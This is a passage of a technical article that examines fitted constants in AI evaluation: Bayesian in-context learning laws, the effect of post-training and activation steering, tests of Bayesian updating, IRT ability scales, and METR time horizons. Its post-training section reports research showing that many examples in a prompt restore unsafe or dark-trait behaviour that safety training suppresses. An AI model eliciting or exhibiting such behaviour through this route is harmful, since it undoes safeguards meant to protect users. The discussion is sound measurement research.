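| 0.6 | 0.11 | 2.71 | 0.633 | 0.759 | 0.873 | 0.897 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 9.33 | 0.804 | 0.827 | 0.877 | 0.897 |

The curves for the four settings differ by less than 0.006 once the prompt has four or more examples, although the prior varies sixfold and K almost twentyfold. A researcher who tested only such prompts would learn almost nothing about the prior or K. Prompts with zero or one example would easily distinguish the four settings.

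Unwanted behavior in a trained assistant is a more favorable case, because the prior is small and the curve starts flat. The prior is then estimated from the length of the flat stretch, since a is minus the slope b times the midpoint. With a midpoint of 20 examples, the prior is 1.8% if b is 0.2 and 0.7% if b is 0.25, so a modest error in the slope changes the prior almost threefold.

### What post-training appears to change

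Arora and colleagues first tested their interpretation on the small networks they had trained on text from five hidden Markov models. They fine-tuned these networks on text from only one of the five processes, using between 1% and 100% as much text as in five passes through the original training data. Past a certain amount, the fitted prior shifted abruptly toward the process used for fine-tuning. With less fine-tuning, the prior could change a lot while P⁺, which they interpret as the network's knowledge of a process, changed little.

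With more fine-tuning, P⁺ also fell for the other four processes. This took about the same amount of fine-tuning in networks of every size, whereas the prior took longer to shift in larger networks. If that trend continued to commercial sizes, the prior would account for less of the effect of post-training.

They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a network to prefer one text over another. DPO lowered P⁺ for every process, including the favored one.

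The law also fitted the retrained networks less well. Its average error was 0.028 before post-training, 0.070 after fine-tuning and 0.085 after DPO, and it reached about 0.11 with the heaviest fine-tuning. The three rival laws fitted about as badly. The constants are therefore least trustworthy in the networks that had changed most.

The real-world comparison used two versions of Llama 3.1 8B: Base, the text predictor, and Instruct, the assistant. The prompts contained many examples of a behavior, sometimes one that safety training is meant to suppress. Instruct had lower fitted priors for unsafe behavior, but with enough examples the fitted probability of the unsafe hypothesis approached one in both versions.

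If the prior alone had changed, K and P⁺ would be the same in both versions, but their fitted values differ widely. The personality tests have two values of P⁺, one for answers that express the trait and one for answers that reject it.

| Test | K, Base | K, Instruct | P⁺, Base | P⁺, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests an assistant should refuse | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.62 and 0.61 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
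| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.62 and 0.53 | 1.00 and 0.98 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61 and 0.63 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
| True-or-false facts | 0.399 | 0.222 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Logic questions | 0.033 | 1.539 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The changes in K are hard to interpret. The logic questions have four options, so Base's P⁺ of 0.23 is no better than guessing. A flat curve contains no information about K, yet K changed most on this test. A lower K on the personality tests need not mean slower learning either. If P⁺ rose from 0.6 to 1 while P⁻ fell from 0.4 to 0.02, log(P⁺/P⁻) would grow almost tenfold, which would more than offset the fall in K.

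P⁺ is more secure because it is the level at which the curve flattens. On the personality tests, Base leveled off not far above 0.5 and Instruct near 1. Base's answers got worse in long prompts, which may have lowered its ceilings. On requests that an assistant should refuse, the ceiling fell by more than half. That could reflect a change in style rather than lost ability, because the score was the probability of one fixed opening phrase, and a model can comply with different wording. The law also fitted this test much worse than the personality tests, with an error for Instruct of 0.19, compared with about 0.02 for the three traits.

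So the evidence supports part of the conclusion. The raw probabilities show, without any fitted prior, that examples in the prompt could still bring back unwanted behavior after post-training. The stronger claim that post-training changed only the prior conflicts with the fitted constants.

On real models, the Bayesian law fit about as well as its non-Bayesian rivals. Its average error across the seven released models was 0.1628, while its rivals' errors ranged from 0.1599 for a logistic law in the logarithm of n to 0.1675 for the power law. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

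In one case, theory predicts that post-training would change only the prior. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds on a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(q/β), where q is the answer's expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The log-odds between two answers therefore shift by the difference in their expected rewards divided by β. If that difference is the same for every prompt, the shift doesn't depend on how many examples the prompt contains. A changed prior would have the same effect, provided each answer corresponds to one hypothesis. But the result describes the optimum for the prompts that training covers, which may not include long prompts full of unwanted behavior.

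Their experiments also show why output curves can't establish that knowledge is intact. They trained small networks on sequences in which one part of the hidden state affected the reward and another part did not. After supervised fine-tuning, a linear probe of the network's activations still had 98% of its original accuracy at recovering the part of the unrewarded information that mattered for the next token. Yet the network's choices responded to the unrewarded information only 15% as strongly as before. The information disappeared only when neither the reward nor next-token prediction required it and the researchers combined very long training with strong weight decay, which shrinks unused weights.

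A curve fitted to a network's outputs would look the same whether the network had lost the information or just stopped using it. The results favor the view that knowledge usually survives post-training, but this evidence comes from the probes, not the fitted curve. It also concerns information that doesn't affect the reward, rather than behavior that training penalizes.

### Changing the prior on purpose

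A better test of a parameter's name is to change the thing it names and see whether that parameter moves and the others stay put. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, attempt this with activation steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it reads a prompt. They compute the vector by averaging the activations for answers that show a certain behavior and subtracting the average for answers that don't. Their model of the combined effect is

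log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength. Unlike before, a converts steering strength into log-odds and b is the offset that represents the prior. The last term is the evidence from the examples. It grows more slowly than N if α is above zero, which allows for the finding in earlier studies that further examples have a diminishing effect.

Suppose b = −8, γ = 2, α = 0.5 and a = 2. Without steering, the log-odds reach zero when 2√N = 8, so the behavior becomes more likely than not at 16 examples. With m = 1 the crossover comes at 9 examples, and with m = 2 at 4. With m = −1 and m = −2 it comes at 25 and 36. In general it comes at

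N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Steering tests this account more strictly than another fit to an unsteered curve would, because a flexible formula can fit a single curve by adjusting all its constants at once. Under steering, the offset has to change in proportion to m, while γ and α stay the same at every strength. The formula would fail if steering made each example more persuasive or changed the shape of the curve. It has four constants, whereas fitting an offset, γ and α separately at each of the experiment's 29 strengths would take 87.

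Bigelow and colleagues ran the main test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each prompt contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement, answered as someone with a particular personality would. The answer matching the personality was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a vector that only made "yes" more likely could not produce the effect. For each of five personalities, they fitted the behavioral model to 725 averages, one for every combination of 29 vector strengths and 25 prompt lengths. Each average covered 100 random sets of examples.

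They then hid a few neighboring strengths at a time and predicted the results. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personalities. For the crossover points it was 0.97. Other models gave similar results:

| Model or task | Correlation for hidden probabilities | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personalities | 0.98 | 0.97 |
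| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | – |
| Traits that the model already tends to show | 0.87 | – |
| Sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 | – |

This is better evidence for the role of the offset than anything in the curve-fitting comparisons. But the test was easier than the correlations suggest. Of the 29 strengths, 21 lay between −1 and 1 at intervals of 0.1, so most hidden strengths were within 0.2 of a fitted one. Many of the probabilities were also close to 1 whatever the strength, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. A sharper test would let γ vary with m and check whether that improved the predictions.

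The formula also works only within a limited range of steering strengths. The researchers excluded strengths of 5 and 10 from the fits because steering that strong pushed answers toward 50% even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini. The researchers suggest that this model may represent the behavior nonlinearly, or that their method failed to find the right vector.

### How much the offset reveals

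Even where the formula predicts well, the fitted prior depends on how evidence is assumed to grow with the number of examples, N. Suppose a curve has its midpoint at 20 examples, where the log-odds rise by 0.2 per example. If evidence grows in proportion to N, the log-odds at N = 0 are −4, a prior of 1.8%. If it grows as √N, they are −8, a prior of 0.03%. The two curves never differ by more than 0.035 in probability, but the priors differ by a factor of more than 50. The difference between two steering strengths doesn't depend on this extrapolation to zero examples, so it is more trustworthy than the prior.

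Averaging over prompts also changes the fitted prior. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula describes average behavior best. Suppose that with no examples, the log-odds average −4 across questions, with a standard deviation of 2. The probability is then 1.8% for a typical question, but the average probability is 6.8%, so a prior fitted to the averages would be nearly four times the typical value.

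The constant shift also has a simpler explanation. With softmax, the log-odds between two tokens equal the difference between their raw scores. Adding a vector near the output changes the scores by fixed amounts and so shifts the log-odds by a constant. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives this exponential reweighting of token probabilities in a simplified model, without appealing to beliefs. The derivation by Bigelow and colleagues also assumes that the model represents concepts as directions in its activations. They steered in a middle layer, so the constant shift was not guaranteed, but finding one doesn't show that the model holds a prior and updates it.

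Bayes' rule adds the log prior odds to the log-odds from the evidence, so a fixed extra piece of evidence would have the same effect as a changed prior, and the formula can't distinguish them. Steering can also change more than one belief at a time. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a model toward sadness also changed its belief in anger.

In an experiment with coin tosses, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish what a belief currently predicts from its weight, meaning how many new observations it is worth. An ideal observer who starts with no preference among possible coins and has seen k heads in n tosses gives the next head a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give 0.5, but one more head raises the probability to 0.60 in the first case and only 0.51 in the second. The formulas above use just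 two fixed hypotheses, so the log-odds describe the whole belief and cannot represent this difference in weight.

The researchers installed beliefs in various ways and then added the same new tosses. In one version, they applied a steering vector only at the last few tosses of a record rather than throughout. After sixteen new tosses, the steered prediction had lost at least 88% of its installed difference in Llama 3.1 8B and at least 76% in Qwen3-8B, while differences that came from real records had lost only about 58%. A neutral passage of the same length left the steered prediction in place, so the loss came from the new evidence. In a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, the steered prediction lasted about as well as one that came from a real record.

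Bigelow's team kept adding the steering vector while the model read the evidence. Under that condition, steering acts as a constant offset that new evidence cannot remove. The offset may persist because the researchers kept adding it rather than because the model retained a new prior.

The coin experiment also casts doubt on whether a model has one belief to measure. Llama 3.1 8B's prediction of the next toss followed the proportion of heads in a record of 64 tosses (slope 0.74) but barely changed with a stated probability (slope 0.01). When the researchers asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, the model's answer instead followed the stated probability and barely changed with the record (slope 0.02). A prior fitted to next-token probabilities may therefore not match one fitted to the model's stated estimates.

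### Does the updating follow Bayes' rule?

A fitted prior is a prior in the strict sense only if the model combines it with evidence according to Bayes' rule. The two fitted formulas cannot test this, because each has a constant that can adjust to fit departures from the rule. In Arora and colleagues' law, the constant is K. A K above 1 may be consistent with the rule when each example contains several tokens. A K below 1, as in eleven of the twelve Llama fits, means that the model gives each example less weight than an ideal learner would. An α above zero in the steering formula has a similar effect.

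Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* by measuring the prior, the likelihood and the posterior separately. For example, they measured the probability a model assigned to each of two novelists being someone's favorite author. They then measured the probability of a remark about that person's reading habits given each author, and the probability of each author given the remark. Bayes' rule requires the change in the log-odds between the authors to equal the log of the ratio of the remark's two probabilities.

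Across 6,460 such comparisons, the actual and required changes had a correlation of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The slope was 0.46 instead of 1, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten typically multiplied them by about three. Random error in the required changes would flatten the slope, but even if it caused all of the scatter, the corrected slope would still be only about 0.84. Larger models came closer to the rule on the whole, though the study covered only base models with up to 15 billion weights.

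Another test has a model read its own answers. These contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change a Bayesian's beliefs. Someone who gives option A a probability of 60% might move to 70% after answering A and to 45% after answering B, but the average, weighted by the probability of each answer, has to remain 60%. In 2024, Falck and colleagues found that language models violated this condition on artificial tasks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested it on ordinary multiple-choice questions by asking Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question repeatedly. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A stable average is necessary for Bayesian updating but doesn't prove it. The drift is a particular problem for interpreting a fitted prior, because it occurs when the model has the least context.

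Other results are more favorable. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models' predictions for biased coins broadly followed Bayesian updating, and attributed most of the deviations to poorly calibrated priors. However, next-toss predictions alone don't show how much evidence a belief is worth. *Same Answer, Different Future* tested nine models and found that a record of 64 tosses counted for only as much as 20 to 53 new ones, depending on the model. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) supports the Bayesian account theoretically, by dividing a model's in-context error into its distance from the ideal Bayesian predictor and an unavoidable part that shrinks as the context grows. This doesn't establish how close any particular commercial model comes to the ideal.

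Models' probabilities tend to be more accurate when they can write out the calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models an invented classification problem with every prior and likelihood stated in the prompt. The models' probabilities soon diverged from the correct ones without written reasoning, but recent models came close to the exact answer when they could use it. On a harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by writing and running a simulation. Writing also helped in the coin experiment, where 64 tosses had the effect of 58 to 67 when models first wrote down the counts. Jiang and Efroni (2026), in *BayesBench*, found that skill at inferring a hidden quantity doesn't reliably carry over to predicting what will happen next. Across seven models, larger ones were better at the inference but not consistently better at the prediction.

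Filbry and colleagues also checked whether a model's probabilities for related events were consistent, for instance whether the probabilities of all outcomes summed to one. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, more than half of the 30 sets of answers were inconsistent for nearly every model and rule. When they asked about all the events in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. In-context learning curves also combine answers from separate prompts, typically 50 or 100 at each length. The prior fitted to such a curve may therefore summarize many conversations without matching the starting belief in any of them.

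## What do ability scores and time horizons measure?

A fitted prior is at least a probability, so a value of 0.2 means something definite even when the estimate is poor. An ability score has no such unit. The two-parameter formula of item response theory (IRT), written for language model i and question j, is

P = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

where σ is the logistic function. Researchers estimate the ability θ_i, the difficulty b_j and the slope a_j together, from one table of right and wrong answers. Those answers leave the zero and the unit of ability open.

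### A scale with no zero and no unit

Take any positive number c and any number d. Replace every ability θ with cθ + d, every difficulty b with cb + d, and every slope a with a/c. Then

(a/c) · [(cθ + d) − (cb + d)] = a(θ − b)

so every predicted probability stays the same. The table applies this to two models, X and Y, and one question.

| Version | Ability of X | Ability of Y | Difficulty | Slope | X's chance | Y's chance |
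|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 38% | 62% |
| Shifted down by 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 38% | 62% |
| Stretched tenfold, then shifted up by 100 | 110 | 120 | 115 | 0.1 | 38% | 62% |

Y has twice the ability of X in the top row and 9% more in the bottom row, and no set of answers could be evidence for one row over another. But comparisons between gaps don't depend on the row. If a third model leads Y by twice as much as Y leads X in one row, it does so in every row.

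Even that depends on the logistic curve. Suppose a researcher reports w = e^θ instead of θ and v = e^b instead of b. The formula becomes P = w^a/(w^a + v^a) and makes the same predictions, but adding a fixed amount to θ now multiplies w by a fixed factor, so steady growth in θ is exponential growth in w. Gregory Lewis argues more broadly in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that if benchmark data can only rank models, we can't use them to tell how fast AI is progressing or whether progress is speeding up. IRT offers a partial answer, since one unit of θ multiplies the odds of success on a slope-1 question by about 2.7. But this only describes test results, and a unit of log-odds need not correspond to a fixed amount of anything else.

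With several abilities, a researcher can also rotate them into one another, as in the earlier example of reasoning and knowledge.

### Fixing the scale by convention

The usual remedy is to choose a zero and a unit. The *Latency-Response Theory Model* (LaRT) does so and proves that its constants are then identifiable. It gives each language model an ability θ and a "speed" τ, where low speed means long written reasoning:

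P(correct) = Φ(a_jθ_i + b_j)

log(length of reasoning) = ω_j − φ_jτ_i + noise

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which has nearly the same shape as σ, and a larger b_j here means an easier question. Ability and speed each have a mean of zero and a variance of one across models, which fixes the zero and the unit of each scale. Their correlation is unconstrained. Reversing the signs of all the θ and all the a would still leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers require the a_j to have a positive sum, and likewise the φ_j. Under these constraints, the data determine the constants if at least three questions have a nonzero a_j and at least three have a nonzero φ_j.

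Three questions are needed because the slopes are estimated from correlations between pairs of questions, and each correlation is the product of two strengths, one per question. Two questions give only one product, say 0.30, which could be 0.6 × 0.5 or 0.75 × 0.4. Three questions give three products. If these are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20, the square of the first strength is 0.30 × 0.24/0.20 = 0.36, so the strengths are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. For K abilities, the general condition is that after any one question is removed, the rest still contain two separate groups, each sufficient to distinguish all K abilities. This requires at least 2K + 1 questions, and rotation usually remains possible even then. LaRT rules out rotation because correctness depends only on ability and length only on speed, which would no longer hold if the two were mixed.

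The proof concerns structural identifiability, and the scores are still relative. An ability of 1 means one standard deviation above the average of the models in the study. Dropping the weakest half of the 138 models would lower the scores of the rest, even though those models had not changed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies the IRT formula to whole benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fit first makes the difficulties sum to zero and gives the slopes a geometric mean of one. Epoch then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the version that Ho and colleagues published, the WinoGrande benchmark had difficulty 0 and slope 1, and the same two models scored 1.81 and 2.65. GPT-5 scores 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that scale and 15% higher on the first, but neither percentage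 is meaningful because both depend on where the scale puts zero. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, uses a third scale, with Kimi K2.7 at 0 and ten points per unit of log-odds.

Fixing two models' scores to set the scale also hides the uncertainty in those scores. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 126.2, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 with no interval. Claude has no interval because Epoch AI fixed its score, not because its ability was measured more precisely. Every other model's interval gives the uncertainty in its position relative to the two fixed models.

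An index score can be interpreted only through the benchmarks behind it. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ. A rise from 140 to 150 takes a model's expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute values are meaningless but that a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Such a difference does change the log-odds of the expected score on a given benchmark by the same amount everywhere, if one number really describes each model. But Ho and colleagues found that one number did not fully describe several Claude models, which did better than their capability scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. *Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to a different collection of benchmarks and compared its results with Epoch's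 only by rank.

### Fixing the scale with human working time

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, ties the scale to something outside the test. Its researchers pay software engineers and other professionals to attempt a set of tasks, and record how long each success takes. They then fit a curve for each AI system. In the formula that METR (2026) gives, written here with logarithms to base 2, the chance that system i succeeds at task j is

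P = σ(β_i(log₂ h_i − log₂ t_j))

where t_j is the human time for the task. This is the IRT formula with log₂ t_j in place of the difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the AI system instead of the task. The constant h_i is the system's 50% time horizon, the human time at which the curve predicts success half the time. Stretching or shifting the scale is no longer possible, because it would change the t_j, and people have measured those with a clock.

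On METR's original tasks, the slope averaged about 0.6. A system with that slope and a two-hour horizon would succeed on 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time, would be 24 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. AI systems usually finish much faster than people. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and the tasks are mostly self-contained work in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

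Time horizons for leading systems have doubled about every four to seven months. Since log₂ h is the ability term in the formula, exponential growth in horizons is the same finding as linear growth in ability.

### How the slope moves the horizon

These estimates are imprecise, as METR's researchers have stressed. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

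Part of the trouble comes from the slope of the fitted curve. Until March 2026, METR's fitting program penalized steep slopes by mistake, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tested the fit for Claude Opus 4.6 by changing the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there count heavily against a steep slope. With those failures removed, the fitted curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so there was little data on long tasks to constrain where the curve crossed 50%.

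METR also fitted the curve in about ten other ways. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. When METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted the results on it, a logistic curve with one slope shared by all systems did best on both error measures. That curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours instead of twelve.

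If all systems share one slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every system, so the two must double at the same rate. METR fits a separate slope for each system in its published horizons, and the two trends are still very similar. However, METR cautions that a curve with two constants can't estimate the two horizons independently, and that better results on hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon.

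METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did unusually well. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.)

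The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The longest estimated task lengths are probably too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. A rough correction lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36% with separate slopes, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and by 6% with a shared slope, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The two estimates nearly agree after the correction. METR does not rely much on the exact numbers, because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

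The tasks have become too easy to measure newer systems well. METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report, and since May it has marked measurements above 16 hours on its website as unreliable.

### Replacing the straight line with a curve

All of these logistic fits assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They compared four formulas for the log-odds of success:

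| Fit | Log-odds of success for system i on task j | What the systems share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes (METR's original) | α_i − β_i log₂ t_j | Nothing |
| Shared slope | α_i − β log₂ t_j | The slope |
| Model 1 | α_i − β f(log₂ t_j) | The slope and the curve f |
| Model 2 | α_i − β b_j | The slope, f and the difficulty of each task |

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and it can rise at any rate but never fall. Without a fixed f, the difficulty scale can again be stretched and shifted, so in Model 1 Nguyen and Fithian set f equal to log₂ t at the shortest and longest tasks.

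Model 2 is a full IRT model. It sets a task's difficulty b_j to f(log₂ t_j) plus one deviation for the task's family and another for the task itself, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. To get a horizon, the researchers average the predicted success over those deviations and find the time at which the average is 50%.

To compare the fits, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They used four scores: the probability assigned to the actual outcomes, the squared error, and two that measure only how well the 50% and 80% horizons separate successes from failures. Each score had three versions that weighted large task families differently, making 12 in all. The shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of the 12, so they used it as the baseline. Models 1 and 2 both had better point estimates than the baseline on all 12.

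The twelve wins are weaker evidence than they sound, because the scores reuse the same predictions and overlap in what they measure. Much of the gain comes from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual systems, the uncertainty is too wide to show which fit is better, and for the strongest ones the fitted curves are nearly the same. Still, the result favors one shared curve over a straight line. METR's earlier attempt with splines probably did no better because it fitted a separate spline to each system.

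### Why ten times longer is not always ten times harder

The fitted f is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so 30-minute tasks in METR's suite are barely harder for AI systems than 2-minute ones.

As a hypothetical example, suppose difficulty rises by 0.4 log-odds between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks, and by 2.0 between 30-minute and 5-hour tasks. A system with a 3-minute horizon then already succeeds on 40% of 30-minute tasks. It needs to gain only 0.4 to reach a 30-minute horizon, which raises its success on 3-minute tasks from 50% to 60%. Reaching a 5-hour horizon takes a further gain of 2.0, which raises its success on 30-minute tasks from 50% to 88% and on 5-hour tasks from 12% to 50%. Both moves multiply the horizon by ten and look the same on METR's chart.

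Horizons in the flat stretch are also harder to estimate. With the same numbers, an error of 0.2 in a system's estimated ability changes its horizon by a factor of 3.2 there, but by only 1.26 in the steeper part. Under Model 2, some horizons in the flat stretch fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian treat this as a question of construct validity, which is whether an estimated quantity measures what it is named after. They ask whether human time predicts difficulty, and whether equal ratios of time mean the same thing along the whole scale. On METR's tasks, human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also assume, without examining it, that the tasks represent real work, that a single ability and a single difficulty suffice, and that human time is meaningful and well measured. The noise in METR's timings already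 casts some doubt on the last assumption.

The flat stretch may come from these particular tasks rather than from AI systems in general. METR observes that with so few tasks, the types that happen to be common at a given length have a lot of influence. There is also no reason to expect the present line to continue for longer tasks. If someone adds tasks that take people weeks, f could flatten again or become steeper.

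### Repeated runs add little

A 50% success rate can mean that a system has an even chance of solving every task, or that it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. METR's data are closer to the second case. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. If six runs at each task were independent coin tosses, all six would have the same result on only 3% of tasks.

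Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs agreed for 83% of system-task pairs across the whole data set. If the shared-slope fit were right and the runs were independent, they would agree for about 60%. Some of the excess arises because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Model 2 also allows for a further correlation between runs, since a system may be unusually good or bad at a particular task.

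This reduces the effective amount of data. If runs have a correlation of r, then n runs give as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent runs. With r = 0.5, six runs are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred would be equivalent to slightly less than 2. Running a system again on the same task therefore adds little information, while a new task adds much more. Model 2 gives less weight to pairs with many runs for this reason. METR's published intervals already account for much of this, because METR calculates them by resampling whole task families, then tasks, then attempts.

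### Abilities labeled in minutes

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted Model 2's abilities, the α_i, without converting them into time. After they stretched and shifted the abilities to match METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). Model 2's horizons were visibly further from METR's.

In the shared-slope fit, log₂ of the horizon is α/β. In Model 2 it is roughly f⁻¹(α/β), the human time whose difficulty equals α/β. The flat stretch covers about 4 of the roughly 17 doublings between the shortest and longest tasks, and every task contributes to the estimate of α. The straight line therefore gave nearly correct abilities, even though it matched human times to the wrong difficulties between 2 and 30 minutes. With a more strongly curved f, the two series would have diverged.

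Nguyen and Fithian argue that if f is truly curved, METR's numbers should be called Rasch abilities rather than time horizons. On this reading, they are positions on the IRT scale that are merely labeled in minutes. They may still be just as useful. None of the fits uses release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When the same points are read as abilities, the log-odds of success rise at a roughly steady rate.

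This reading would also explain why the Epoch Capabilities Index tracks horizons, since two abilities on log-odds scales should have a roughly linear relationship. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line from their capability scores to the logarithm of METR's horizons had an R² of 0.85. When the index launched, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. Epoch can combine dozens of benchmarks because it doesn't have to collect human completion times, but it needs METR's scale to express a score in hours.

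### Constant risk as an alternative

A different formula assumes that each minute of work carries the same small chance of a fatal mistake. The success rate then decays exponentially with human time t, as 2^(−t/H), where H is the human time at which it is one half. This formula has one constant per system instead of two.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) tested it on 3,840 attempts at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Holmes and Schmitt took the human time for each problem from its five fastest recorded solvers. They sorted the problems into six groups by human time and fitted the curve to the groups' average success rates. Across the 22 model configurations with the best coverage, the median R² was 0.92. For GPT-5.4, the half-success time H was 4.07 hours, close to the 4.28 hours from a METR-style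 logistic fit.

The R² overstates the quality of the fits. Each fit used at most six points, and Holmes and Schmitt left out any group in which every attempt failed, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Using eight groups instead of six changed GPT-5.4's H to 5.01 hours.

The two formulas differ most on long tasks. If both curves have the same 50% and 80% points, the exponential one predicts 6% success at four times the 50% horizon and the logistic one predicts 16%. At ten times the horizon, the predictions are 0.1% and 6%. For the strongest models, only three or four of the 50 problems were longer than the 50% horizon, so the data provide little evidence about this range. METR's held-out tests don't show which formula is better either, because a Weibull curve, which includes exponential decay as a special case, predicted about as well as the ordinary logistic.

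Holmes and Schmitt doubt that the idea behind the formula suits Project Euler, because its problems usually depend on one mathematical insight rather than a long chain of steps that could each go wrong. They consider the good fit encouraging but not decisive, and call the horizons benchmark-specific summaries.

### When human time predicts little

Anchoring ability scores to human time works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this method to nine existing benchmarks and treated a horizon as meaningless if more than half the systems had slopes below 0.25.

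Questions about videos failed that test when time was measured by video length. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, its score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. On another benchmark, GPT-4o mini's accuracy also barely changed with the length of the part of the video needed for the answer. The success of OpenAI's o1 on freelance programming jobs had no significant relation to the price of the job, which should reflect the hours it takes. METR suggests that a plain percentage score may be more informative in such cases.

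For many benchmarks, only an overall score is published, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and a slope. In those cases, METR assumed a slope of 0.6. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where the true slope is much steeper, this assumption greatly exaggerated o4-mini's horizon. Even where horizons make sense, they differ between domains. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning.

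The largest test of the anchor comes from ordinary office work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from a US government database of occupations. An output counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. With human time t in minutes, the fitted log-odds were

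1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ t

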